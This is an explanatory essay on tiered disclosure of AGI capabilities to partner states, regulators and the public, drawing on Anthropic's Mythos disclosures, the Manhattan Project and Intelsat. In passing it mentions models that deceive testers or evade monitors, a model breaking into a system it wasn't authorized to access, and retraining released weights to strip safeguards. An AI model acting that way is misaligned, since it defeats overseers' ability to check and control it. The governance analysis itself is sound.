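# Tiered Disclosure of AGI Capabilities and Plans to Partner States, Regulators and the Public

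## Who could be told, and what there is to tell

Tiered disclosure means telling different audiences different amounts about the same thing, on different conditions and often at different times. Governments handle weapons programmes and intelligence this way, and security researchers do much the same with software flaws. Under this approach, a project building artificial general intelligence (AGI) would tell its partner states the most, send regulators and legislators confidential reports, and give the public notices and summaries.

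Definitions of AGI vary. According to *AGI*, a short explainer by the AI evaluation organisation METR, the term commonly refers to a hypothetical system that would match or exceed humans across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* defines it more strictly, as a system that can do essentially all human cognitive tasks at least as well as top experts. No single person can do this, though a large group of experts pooling their skills might. An AGI project is a private, national or international organisation that builds AI to roughly this stricter standard. Several companies have announced plans to build AGI.

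### Why the staff know first

The people who build a model learn what it can do before anyone else because nobody else has it. They test it while it is still in training, then use it inside their own organisation, often before or without public release. This use is called internal deployment.

*System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the dates for one case. (A system card is a developer's published report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards.) Early signs in training suggested very strong abilities, so the company held a 24-hour review of the model's behaviour, then opened an early version to staff on 24 February 2026. The card came out six weeks later, on 7 April. Some outside testers, including government organisations, had tried the model before then. Anthropic chose to publish the card even though it was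 not putting the model on general sale.

The gap could grow. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, argue that the most advanced systems will always exist first inside the company that develops them, and that competition gives the company reasons to keep them there. AI researchers are its scarcest and most valuable labour, so a model that can do their work helps the leading company extend its lead, and selling the model gives away some of that advantage. Stix and colleagues forecast that a growing number of systems will probably never be released, but they admit that outsiders know little about how companies use their models internally.

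After a public release, customers and researchers probe the model and find problems. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that internal use gives outsiders no such signals. The paper contrasts this with medicine, where drug companies must file trial protocols and results with the US Food and Drug Administration before and during testing, when people understand the risks least.

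### Three audiences, five kinds of information

A project has three audiences beyond its staff. Members, or partner states, take part in the project and share in governing it. Overseers, including boards, regulators, legislative committees and auditors, are responsible for checking it. The public is everyone else, which includes voters and journalists but also rival developers, criminals and foreign intelligence services. A project cannot tell voters and journalists something without also telling the others.

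What there is to tell comes in five kinds, and they differ a good deal in how much harm disclosure could do.

The level of capability reached is the simplest thing to disclose, and a single comparison can convey it. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) repeats figures from Anthropic's announcement that Mythos Preview turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks, while the company's previous flagship managed two. Safety findings are the results of tests on whether a model deceives its users or evades its monitors, along with any safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. These findings are riskier to publish because a description of a weak monitor helps anyone trying to evade it, perhaps including the model itself.

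Of the things that could be disclosed, methods and model weights would help a thief most. The weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it, so handing them over hands over the capability itself. Plans for use cover who will use the system and for what, such as whether the project means to automate its own research, or whether a government means to seek a decisive capability, one that would let its holder overpower or dictate to all rivals. These plans reveal nothing about how to build a model, yet a member state or a legislator may care about them more than anything else. Incidents are things that went wrong or nearly did, such as a leak of weights or a model that broke into a system it wasn't authorized to access.

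### What makes a tier

A tier is a group of recipients entitled to the same information under the same conditions of secrecy and timing. One audience can include several tiers. For example, a committee chair with a security clearance and an ordinary legislator are both overseers, but they may receive very different information.

A disclosure tier specifies the recipient, the level of detail, the delay, and the means of checking that the disclosure is complete. The delay usually runs from a reporting trigger, which is a date, event or measurement that obliges a project to report. One possible trigger is crossing a capability threshold, a predefined level of ability at which a developer must act.

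The means of checking matters because recipients cannot see what a project has left out. Without a check, they cannot tell a full account from a half-truth, a statement that is accurate but misleads by what it omits. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) concede in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that, under their own reporting scheme, a developer could understate the risks of its internal models if no outsider can examine them. They point to outside access as the remedy. In 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models.

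Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a public risk report on Mythos Preview with some passages redacted, describes a weaker check. Anthropic promised to show the unredacted text to its technical staff and some outside reviewers, and to ask all of them whether the redactions were appropriate. This is better than nothing, but the company still chooses who sees the unredacted version.

### Why projects keep secrets, and why others object

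Projects fear theft, especially of weights, and misuse, since some findings double as instructions. They also fear that rivals could copy a method, or speed up their own internal research on hearing that a competitor had moved most of its computing power to such work. Finally, they fear embarrassment. Anthropic gives two reasons for its cuts, the risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity. No company would announce that it was withholding information to avoid embarrassment, so outsiders have trouble ruling that motive out. Charnock and colleagues still treat embarrassment as a real drawback of disclosure. A developer that must publish whatever it finds about its own weak controls may decide not to look very hard.

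The first reason for disclosure is safety review, since outsiders catch mistakes that insiders miss. Lawmakers also need information, or they write rules for the previous technology. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act did not address foundation models at all, though these general-purpose systems underlie most current AI products. Stix and colleagues also worry that a company whose AI improves itself in secret could gain unchecked economic and political power before anyone noticed, which would harm democratic institutions. Laws in California, New York and the European Union already require some reporting, and some critics object to developing AGI in secret at all.

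These reasons pull against each other only when the same facts must go to everyone. Tiering is an attempt to avoid that.

### An example: unknown flaws in software

Suppose a model learns to find software flaws that nobody knew about. An attacker who knows of such a flaw can break into machines running the program until its maker writes a patch and users install it. The information in this case can be divided quite cleanly into parts.

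| Recipient | Detail | Delay | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | That a model has reached this level | Days or weeks | Weak, unless the developer commits itself in advance |
| A regulator | Test methods and results | Before wide use | Its own testers run the model |
| Each affected software maker | The flaw in its own product, with steps to reproduce it | None | It reproduces the flaw |

Each software maker needs one fact from the developer, because only that maker can act on it. That maker is also the best placed to check what it is told. The software makers have no general claim to oversee the developer.

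Security researchers worked out most of this arrangement long before AI was used to find flaws. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, gives the maker 90 days before it publishes the details. In July 2025 the team announced that it would also publish a notice within about a week of each report, giving the maker, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but nothing that would help an attacker find the flaw (Willis, 2025). A typical entry in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025) lists little more than Microsoft, Windows, a report date of 17 July and a deadline of 15 October.

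Willis thinks that even that much disclosure would not help attackers, partly because everyone already assumes that complex software has flaws. This argument works less well for AI, because people do not already assume that a model can find such flaws in bulk, and rivals who hear that one can will learn that the effort pays off. Public notice therefore seems worthwhile only if defenders act on it faster than imitators do, which is an empirical question.

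 Anthropic's experience gives some idea of how fast defenders can move.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic told the public that Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, but it withheld nearly all the details. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws found by its models to the maintainers of 680 open-source projects, who to its knowledge had patched 629, about one in eight. Some of the rest may be false alarms, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check. But outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, so many real flaws must remain unpatched, and publishing them all at once would have helped attackers.

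The public instead gets a ledger, where Anthropic posts a hash of each flaw's full description. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the text. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, and any change to the description would produce a different one. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each entry starts with only the hash and a date. Anthropic adds severity ratings once the maintainer has the report, and names the project and the type of flaw when the disclosure window closes. Anyone can then download the description, recompute the hash and check whether it matches. A match proves that Anthropic did not rewrite the description after posting the hash, but the check cannot reveal flaws that Anthropic never entered.

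Even so, outsiders have used the ledger. Nearly three weeks after the ledger launched, the security vendor VulnCheck complained that ten findings were still hidden after Anthropic's 90-day deadline. VulnCheck could make that complaint only because Anthropic had published both the entries and the deadline. Anthropic also sets the deadline. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others reported from January 2027, and allows the company to adjust deadlines in extenuating circumstances.

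### An early attempt to match information to recipients

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) tries to do this sorting for advanced AI in general. It divides what a developer knows into three categories. Information on development and deployment, such as training methods, computing hardware and upcoming training runs, goes only to government. Information on risks and harms goes to government, other developers and independent experts, as does information on mitigations, meaning safeguards and internal controls. Developers receive reports only if they contribute their own, which gives them a reason to join and keeps out free-riders.

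Kolt and colleagues also say that a government body receiving this information should be impartial and able to keep it secure, understand it and act on it. Few bodies meet all of these requirements, and the combination is what they call a new "muscle" that governments will have to develop. They would let a developer send evidence of a dangerous ability to some agencies and not others.

The proposal's categories overlap. Other developers would see a model's safeguards but not how it was built, and a technique for making a model behave well belongs to both categories. Kolt and colleagues offer worked lists for cybersecurity and biology but no precise boundary. They ask, but do not answer, whether a report should be due a set number of days before release or when a model crosses some threshold, and whether government should hear before the experts. They list false or incomplete reports as a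 danger, and suggest auditors and legal penalties if reporting becomes compulsory.

The general public also has no tier of its own. In the cybersecurity list, government, rival AI developers and experts learn when a model has discovered new flaws, but the list doesn't mention the companies whose software has the flaws. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) comes closer to including them by proposing a clearinghouse that would collect evidence of dangerous abilities and pass the noteworthy reports to defenders who can respond.

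For now, developers mostly decide for themselves what to disclose and to whom. Charnock and colleagues expect this to continue until people understand better which disclosures are risky. Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and at first it required them to keep their findings inside the programme. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic changed the terms in May 2026 so that partners could share findings with regulators, industry groups, open-source maintainers and the public, provided they followed responsible disclosure norms. The second rule looks better than the first, since a flaw in shared software concerns many firms outside the programme, but Anthropic wrote both rules. Any case of tiered disclosure, whoever runs the project, therefore raises the questions of who should set the limits on sharing and whether those limits are right.

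## The Manhattan Project: what Britain, Congress and the public were told

The Manhattan Project was the US Army's programme of 1942 to 1946 to build atomic bombs, with British and Canadian help. Nobody planned its disclosure in tiers. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted each person to know only what his own job required. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history, he applied the same rule to members of Congress and senior officials. He and his superiors made exceptions when the project needed something from outsiders, such as British physicists or congressional money, and those needs mostly explain who was told what and when.

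### Britain and Canada

British scientists started first, and their 1941 report persuaded the Americans that a bomb was feasible. But by the end of 1942 the United States was paying for most of the work and had begun to withhold information from the British, who found that the Americans used the need-to-know rule as an excuse. The dispute lasted for months, until President Roosevelt and Winston Churchill signed an agreement in Quebec on 19 August 1943.

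In the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), reproduced by Atomic Archive, Britain and the United States promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else without each other's consent. Neither would pass information to third parties unless both agreed. Churchill also left it to the American president to decide what commercial benefit Britain should get from atomic energy after the war.

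The agreement set up a Combined Policy Committee in Washington with six members. The Americans were Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, and two science administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant. Britain had two seats and Canada one. The committee agreed the programme of work, reviewed its progress, shared out scarce materials and settled disputes over what the agreement meant.

How much a British participant could learn depended on his position and his field. Committee members and their immediate technical advisers could exchange all information. Researchers could exchange information fully, but only with people in the other country working on the same part of the problem. Neither side had a general right to information about the design, construction and operation of large plants, though the committee would approve ad hoc arrangements where these helped to finish the bomb sooner. Because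 the large plants were American, this rule restricted the British considerably. British scientists worked at Los Alamos, where the project designed the bomb, but had almost no access to the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington state.

Canada had a seat on the committee but did not sign the agreement, so it had no say over the bomb's use. Its prime minister learned the terms from a copy that Churchill sent him "for his most secret information", according to the catalogue of the Churchill Archives Centre (1943).

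Britain exercised its right of consent on 4 July 1945, twelve days before the first test, when its representative told the committee that his government agreed to the bomb's use against Japan. By then the Americans had chosen the targets and the timing without the British. The clause required the Americans to ask for Britain's consent but did not give Britain a share in the decision.

### Seven congressional leaders and a budget line

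For its first years the project ran on money that Congress had already appropriated to the Army, so Groves did not need to tell Congress anything. Then its leaders estimated that they would need at least $600 million for fiscal year 1945. They could not hide that much without help, and Roosevelt told them to brief the leaders of both parties.

On 18 February 1944, Stimson, Bush and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, briefed House Speaker Sam Rayburn and the two party leaders in the House of Representatives, John McCormack and Joseph Martin, in Rayburn's office. Stimson described the project's history, its cost so far and the total it would need. Bush explained the science and how destructive the weapon was likely to be, and Marshall discussed its place in the strategy for winning the war. In June, Stimson and Bush repeated the briefing for four senators: the two party leaders,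 Alben Barkley and Wallace White, and the two senior members of the military spending subcommittee, Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges.

More than a year before Hiroshima, these seven men learned the project's purpose in fair detail. They promised silence in return, and the House leaders agreed to get the money through committee without its purpose being disclosed. The reporter Catie Edmondson, interviewed in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, traced $800 million of the money to a line headed "expediting production" in the 1944 military spending bill. She read the floor debates in both chambers and found that nobody had asked about it.

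The briefings provided little oversight. Edmondson quotes Thomas's memoir, in which Thomas says he had never before heard the word "fission". One senator was invited by telephone an hour beforehand and was told not to let even his staff know where he was going. A legislator in that position can't consult a physicist of his own, so he can only approve or refuse the money after hearing the case from the people who want it.

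The usual count of seven or eight informed legislators leaves out those who heard a little. Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, recalled in his *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* to Stimson on 25 February 1945 that he and Marshall had testified about the project behind closed doors and off the record, and that a House subcommittee had heard of it "in a general way" (Patterson, 1945). Two weeks before the memorandum, he had told another subcommittee that the project had cost $1.2 billion and was most important to winning the war, then declined to answer several further questions. The sites employed 120,000 people, and other members had heard rumours of waste from constituents.

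Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House Appropriations Committee, was not satisfied with this. He had tried to inspect the project a year earlier, but Patterson had talked him out of it. On 24 February 1945 Patterson and Groves met Engel and two of his colleagues. Patterson told the congressmen he did not know the nature of the project himself, but the best scientists and companies in the country stood behind it. Engel replied that he had a duty to ask what the money was for and would demand an investigation unless he learned more. His colleagues suggested a rough breakdown of spending on land, roads, housing and industrial plant. Patterson recommended giving it to Engel, since the subcommittee's report was due on the House floor within days and the figures would probably satisfy him "for the time being".

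In May, after further pressure, Engel and four other members of the Appropriations Committee spent two days at the uranium plants in Tennessee, with Groves as their guide. They came back convinced that the Army had spent the money well. They could probably judge the housing and the roads, but not whether the weapon would work or what the country ought to do with it. The senators did not get their own tour until after Japan had surrendered.

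Secrecy towards Congress had some justification. Rayburn later told a historian that he once caught one of the briefed congressmen with a reporter who had evidently just heard the secret. Rayburn told the reporter that a good American would not write about it, and the reporter did not.

### Truman as senator, vice-president and president

As a senator, Harry Truman led a committee on waste in war production, which in June 1943 began asking about the Army's land purchases near Pasco, Washington, for the Hanford works. Stimson telephoned him on 17 June. In the transcript reposted in *Truman* (2005), a personal blog post, Stimson said the plant was part of a very important secret development and that he was one of "two or three men in the whole world" who knew about it. Truman let the matter go. Stimson's figure was far too low, since his own policy group had more than three members, not counting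 the scientists.

Truman knew in 1943 that something secret was going on at Pasco. That July he wrote to an acquaintance that he had heard the plant would help to make a tremendous explosive for a secret weapon, and his putting this in an ordinary letter rather supports Stimson's caution. So the common account that he learned of the project's existence only on the day after Roosevelt's death, given for example in the National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Leaders*, can't be quite right. But nobody properly briefed him during his twelve weeks as vice-president in 1945. His predecessor, Henry Wallace, had much more access in the same office. Wallace had heard about the uranium research in July 1941 and sat in when Bush reported to Roosevelt that October, as the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* records.

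Truman became president on 12 April 1945. Stimson mentioned the project to him soon afterwards, then wrote on 24 April to ask for a proper talk. The full briefing took place the next day and lasted no more than 45 minutes. Groves brought 23 pages and Stimson three. Groves (1945), in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, put the force of each bomb at 5,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT and also covered the factories, the British, foreign research and the plans for use. Truman kept interrupting and complained that he did not like to read papers.

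The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *The Most Awful Responsibility*, doubts that anyone could have absorbed so much in that time, and thinks Truman misunderstood important things later on. On 25 July Truman wrote in his journal that the target would be "a purely military one". Wellerstein takes this as an honest mistake, though he says that most scholars disagree. It is also unclear whether Truman expected two bombs within days of each other. A telegram shown to him gave dates for bombs "of tested type", the plutonium design, but did not mention that a uranium bomb would be ready at nearly the same time. If Wellerstein is right, Truman, the one man entitled to know everything, misunderstood the plans even though he could have learned the facts.

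### The Smyth Report and its rules

The public heard nothing official before Hiroshima. In June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked every American editor and broadcaster not to mention atomic energy or certain materials, including uranium, thorium and heavy water. Groves had resisted, fearing that the request might do more harm than good. His fear was understandable, since the list itself hinted at what the government wanted to hide. The Army's censors also read about 370 newspapers. They let papers near the big sites print local news about land and jobs, because total silence would have drawn more attention.

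On 6 August 1945 the White House announced the bomb. Six days later the government released a book-length history of how scientists and engineers had made it. Groves had commissioned the history from Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist, well before anyone knew the bomb would work. A photograph in an online Department of Energy history (2013) shows Smyth discussing the report with a colleague at Berkeley in autumn 1944.

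Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, and his assistants wrote rules for what the report could contain and then edited it to match. Information first had to be worth releasing. It qualified if a reader needed it for a reasonable understanding of the project as a whole, or if it was of real scientific interest and likely to help American scientists. It then had to meet one of these conditions:

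- Competent scientists generally knew it already.
- They could deduce or guess it from what they knew, together with the fact that the project had succeeded.
- It had no real bearing on the production of bombs.
- A group of fifteen scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it in a well-equipped college laboratory within a year.

These are good rules, better than most that governments have written since. The last one replaces the question of whether a fact is dangerous, which people can argue about endlessly, with an estimate of how long a competent rival would need to discover it. The second reflects the fact that the Hiroshima explosion had already revealed the biggest secret, that a bomb could work at all.

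*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)* included the physics because scientists everywhere already knew much of it, but left out most of the chemistry, metallurgy and ordnance. It also omitted implosion, the method of squeezing plutonium that set off the Nagasaki bomb. Most of its statements were accurate, but the omissions made the bomb look far more like the work of physicists alone than it was. Some of the gaps predated the editing. Smyth noted that the project's early records often left out plutonium, and even the bomb itself, for security reasons.

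Truman made the final decision to publish the report. The Quebec Agreement also required British consent, which James Chadwick, who led the British scientists, gave despite his doubts about releasing so much. In the foreword, Groves told readers that the report contained everything the public could have for now, and that anyone who disclosed or obtained more without authority risked prosecution under the Espionage Act.

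Critics complained for years that the report had told Soviet engineers which methods worked and so saved them from trying the ones that didn't. Groves thought some official account was unavoidable because thousands of scientists were about to return to their universities, and without an agreed limit on what they could disclose, each would have set their own. Soviet officials valued the book and had about 30,000 copies of a Russian translation printed by early 1946. How much it helped them depends on what information they already had.

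### What Moscow already had

Soviet agents in London knew of the British research by the autumn of 1941. In February 1943, a year before Rayburn's briefing, American counterintelligence officers learned that information from the Berkeley laboratory was reaching Soviet officials. By April 1944 another agent had collected considerable technical information from the Chicago laboratory, which worked on plutonium. The worst losses were at Los Alamos, where Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist on the British team, passed on a substantial part of the bomb's design, and David Greenglass, an American Army sergeant, supplied more.

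Groves's staff knew about the leaks at Berkeley and Chicago and believed they had stopped them in time. Aftergood (2014), in *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, quotes a 1944 page of the project's internal history, according to which prompt action prevented the loss of "any substantial amount" of information. The staff did not discover the Los Alamos espionage until after the war. When Truman told Stalin at Potsdam on 24 July 1945 that the United States had a powerful new weapon, Stalin already knew far more about it than the congressmen who had toured the plants.

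Compared with all this, the Smyth Report probably helped the Soviet Union only a little. It contained nothing on implosion, which Fuchs had described. But Soviet officials could give it to any engineer without exposing a spy, and they could learn from it which American methods had worked on an industrial scale. A deletion may also have helped them. The first version mentioned an unexpected "poisoning" effect that had nearly stopped the Hanford reactors. The Princeton edition left this out, and Soviet readers reportedly noticed the difference.

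Most members of Congress did not know about the bomb, but the seven leaders knew its purpose, price and likely power, and a dozen or so committee members knew that a vast secret project existed. The common claim that the government kept the secret from Congress but not from Moscow is therefore only partly true. The Soviet Union had the technical detail, which no congressman had asked for. Refusing Engel his cost figures did nothing to stop Fuchs, who had a clearance and a job that required him to know the design. However, Groves's officers found no wartime espionage against the project by Germany or Japan, the enemies that the secrecy was first meant to stop. Daniel Kokotajlo and others who compare AGI projects with this one should consider both results.

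### How Congress cut Britain off

Roosevelt and Churchill had initialled a further paper at Hyde Park in September 1944, which Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944) reproduces. In it they rejected a suggestion that they tell the world about the bomb to bring it under international control. They also agreed that full collaboration between their countries should continue after Japan's defeat until both decided to end it. Roosevelt seems to have told none of his atomic advisers about the paper. When the British raised it in 1945, the Americans could not find their copy, which someone had filed among naval papers, apparently because "tube alloys" sounded like a part for ships.

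Congress knew of neither agreement. In September 1945 Kenneth McKellar, a senior senator from Tennessee, where the uranium plants stood, wrote to Truman to oppose giving the "formula" to "Russia, England, Canada or to any other nation". He evidently didn't know that the British and Canadians had helped to work it out (McKellar, 1945, *Excerpts of Letter from Senator Kenneth McKellar to President Harry Truman*). In February 1946, news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada that included a British physicist made sharing even less popular.

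Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946. It gave control of atomic energy to a civilian commission and created a category of "restricted data", which covered how to design weapons, produce their fuel and use that fuel for power. Such data stay secret until someone decides to release them, so much of this information is still secret. The Act made no exception for wartime partners. It even barred exchanges of information on industrial uses until Congress was satisfied that enforceable international safeguards existed.

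Truman had begun the break himself that April, when he refused a British request for help in building production plants, the subject on which the Quebec terms had promised least. Britain continued alone and tested its own bomb in 1952.

Brien McMahon, the senator who sponsored the Act, reportedly told Churchill that year that he would never have put it forward had he known of the Quebec Agreement. But earlier disclosure to Congress might have ended the partnership sooner. When leading senators learned the terms in 1947, they were struck most by Britain's power to veto the use of an American weapon. They wanted the clause removed, and it was gone by January 1948. Earlier disclosure would at least have let Congress make an informed decision, and shown the British in 1943 how little a president's private promise was worth. The British public waited longest for the text. UK Parliament's *Articles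 of agreement governing collaboration between the authorities of the United States* (1943) lists its publication as a government paper in 1954.

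## Intelsat and the AGI consortium modelled on it: what member states would see

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes Intelsat, a satellite consortium founded in 1964, as a model for an AGI project run by several countries. Forethought is a research group that studies the arrival of very advanced AI. In Intelsat, the United States kept most of the votes, but its partners got access to the technology. The Quebec Agreement of 1943 had done nearly the reverse, giving Britain a veto over the use of the atomic bomb but hardly any knowledge of the large production plants.

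### Open data under American management

In the early 1960s the United States was behind in the space race but ahead in communications satellites, and it wanted a quick success that would also impress developing countries. In 1962 Congress set up COMSAT, a private company, to build a global satellite system with other nations. Two years later the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements that created Intelsat to own the system. COMSAT managed it for the first fifteen years.

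Intelsat based members' votes on international telephone traffic, which gave the United States 60.1% at the start and, under the rules, never less than 50.5%. The United States could block any decision, but to pass fourteen kinds of important decision it needed the support of members with another 12.5% of the votes. For some of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members hadn't agreed after 60 days, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them permanently. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

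Members invested capital and paid for their use of the satellites. In return they got the service, a share of the profits, the right to own ground stations, a chance to win contracts, and "free access to all inventions, technical data and information". The quoted phrase is Forethought's summary of a legal text, which may well attach conditions, for instance on what a member could do with the data.

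European governments cared a lot about this right. They had considered threatening to build a rival system, found that their technology wasn't good enough, and settled for access to American technology and a say in running Intelsat. The United States probably risked little by agreeing, because it was the only member that could launch satellites. A partner that learned how to build one still needed an American rocket, and Europe had no launcher of its own until Ariane in 1979.

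The right also covered only information that Intelsat had. Armed forces built separate, classified satellite systems, and US arms-export rules made it hard for an international body to get technical information from them. Intelsat could operate without that information because telephone calls and television didn't depend on military satellites. But a single AGI model might both write software for a bank and plan an air campaign. Forethought accepts that the United States might be less willing to share technology with military uses, and that the law could obstruct sharing even if every government agreed to it.

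The United States lost control of Intelsat under new agreements that took effect in 1973, which capped its vote at 40% and ended COMSAT's management after a transition. By the 1980s Intelsat had regional competitors, including a European one. It is hard to tell whether free access to technical data helped these competitors emerge sooner, because European governments also paid for their own satellite research.

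### Nine founders and a draft treaty

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases a plan on this history and includes a draft treaty in plain English. Its author describes it as work in progress and is sure that many of the specifics are wrong, so a gap in the draft may be an oversight.

The plan has nine founding members. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share sensitive intelligence as the "Five Eyes". The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join because the chip industry depends on them. Other countries, including China, and very large companies could buy in later, though companies would get no vote. The project would hire one or more existing AI companies to build the system, and members would need the project's permission to train their own frontier models.

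The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and votes would follow equity. The other eight founders would share 15%. The plan sets aside 10% for countries that accept the limits on training, and later members could buy the remaining 23%. Most questions would need only a simple majority, so the United States could settle them alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. These decisions include when to deploy a model, when to release its weights and what constraints to put on the "model spec", which sets out how the model should behave.

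The main text also requires two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree to major decisions. The draft treaty leaves this condition out. If only the founders' votes counted, before anyone else had bought in, the United States would hold 52 of 67 points, or 78%, and under the draft treaty it could make every major decision without the support of any ally.

Two physical safeguards are meant to stop the United States from taking everything once AGI exists. The project would put half its data centres on US territory and the rest in other founding countries, with shutdown switches accessible to the leaders of all nine founders. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless six founders agreed. This split custody protects stored copies better than a model in daily use, because a computer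 normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model.

Neither safeguard gives a founder any information. A piece of an encrypted file doesn't show what the model can do, so Canada could refuse to help decrypt the file but would have to learn elsewhere whether refusing was wise. The switches are meant for use if one country seizes the project, but they have the same weakness, because a government that learns of the seizure some weeks late may no longer have a working switch.

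The draft treaty gives members three benefits that cooperative non-members don't get: profits in proportion to their investment, influence over decisions, and the right to buy frontier chips. It has no clause on members' access to information, although Forethought takes Intelsat as its model and Intelsat's members had a right to information. But a member that wants to train a large model itself must accept oversight, so that the project can verify that the model won't be able to automate AI research.

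Representatives on the board of governors would presumably see some papers, but only countries with more than 1% of the investment get a seat. Eight founders share 15%, an average of just under 2% each. If their shares were proportional to the size of their economies, New Zealand's would be well below 1%, and it would have no representative on the board despite being a founding member.

### What a member would have to know to vote

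The draft treaty defines a safe model as one that the project has tested extensively to minimise the risk of losing control of it, and that cannot help anyone carry out catastrophic plans, such as making a new bioweapon. A member voting on deployment therefore needs the results of both kinds of test. It also needs to know how hard the testers tried, since a model that gives no useful help in an afternoon of questions may give plenty after a month of them. It should hear about any incidents during internal deployment, who would get the model, and the downsides of a delay, including how close rivals are. The project can share all of this without disclosing the weights or the training methods. But a member that only reads the results has to trust whoever wrote them, so its own testers should be able to run the model before the vote.

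Releasing the weights calls for more caution because the project can switch off a model it runs itself, but nobody can take back weights once they are public. Anyone with enough computing power can then retrain the model until it stops refusing dangerous requests. The draft defines a secure model as one that people cannot realistically alter into an unsafe one. To judge that, a member needs tests of the model after skilled people have tried to remove its safeguards, and an estimate of the resources they used. It should also ask how soon someone else will publish an equally strong model, since a release adds less danger if one is about to appear anyway. A full record of these tests would also serve as instructions for removing the safeguards. For most members, the results and the estimate of resources would be enough.

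A change to the model spec may need the deepest access of the three, though it looks the least technical. The draft's example is a constraint that prevents the AI from being loyal to any single country or person. Sharing the text is easy, and members should see all of it, including any part that the project keeps secret. But the text records only what the developers intended. To find out whether the model secretly favours the US government or one of its officials, members would have to examine the training data, the training process and the trained model, which are also the things most worth stealing.

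Member states could appoint inspectors rather than each looking for themselves. Anthropic's recent arrangement with METR gives some idea of what inspectors can see. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks and incidents, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may dispute these in public without revealing what the company cut.

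A report on those terms would probably be enough for a vote on deployment, but it is less clear that inspectors could rule out a hidden loyalty without knowing the architecture. A consortium would at least have the advantage that its founders could choose their own inspectors. Anthropic and OpenAI now choose who reviews them, which some experts regard as a threat to the reviewers' independence.

### More members, more leaks

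Each new member adds people and networks from which secrets can leak. Klaus Fuchs, who passed atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, came to Los Alamos with the British team. Forethought lists this risk among the disadvantages of an international project compared with a purely American one. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) raises the same problem about a project that draws its staff from nearly 200 countries.

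Forethought proposes giving a small founding group full access to the technology and a larger group of later members less. It leaves open how a project could withhold a small class of technologies that favour attackers. The Five Eyes countries have decades of practice in sharing secrets. The other four founders would be included because of their role in the chip industry, which is a reason to want them in the project but doesn't show that they can protect its secrets.

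Members also don't need full access to vote. If they received test results, incident reports and plans, and only their inspectors saw training methods, a rival would learn from a leak at a ministry in The Hague how capable the model was, but not how to build it. That knowledge can still lead a rival to work faster, but the leak would do much less damage than the loss of the weights.

Another reason not to copy Intelsat's clause word for word is that members of an AGI consortium could do more with what they learned. An Intelsat partner that had learned everything about the satellites still had no rocket to launch one. Under the draft treaty, members may buy the chips on which frontier models run, so a member that had also learned the training methods would be well on the way to its own AGI. The treaty would forbid it to use those methods without permission, but a state that left the treaty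 would keep the knowledge.

### Shareholders in place of members

Bostrom prefers an open global investment model to a consortium. In this model, one or more companies develop AGI under the rules of a host government, probably the American one, and people, funds and governments all over the world buy their shares. Even strategic rivals could invest, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Some classes of share might carry a thousand times as many votes as others. The main attraction is that most of what the model needs already exists. Courts and investors know how property rights work, while a new treaty organisation could take years to set up and might then run a project badly.

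A state that bought shares would depend on what the company told its investors. A listed company generally has to give important news to all investors at once, which means making it public. Japan's government, with a tenth of the shares, would be entitled to about as much information as someone with one share. Investor rules also cover what matters to the company's value, and safety evidence doesn't always qualify. A failed training run that cost billions would qualify, but signs that a model had deceived its testers might not, unless they threatened sales or exposed the company to a lawsuit.

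A large shareholder could bargain for a board seat and see more that way. But the US government can already restrict foreign investors' votes and access to information in defence companies. It can also compel a company to disclose its capabilities, and Bostrom suggests regular meetings between the AGI firm and a government task force, or even posting officials inside the firm. The host government would then be in the top tier, with foreign shareholders only a little above the general public.

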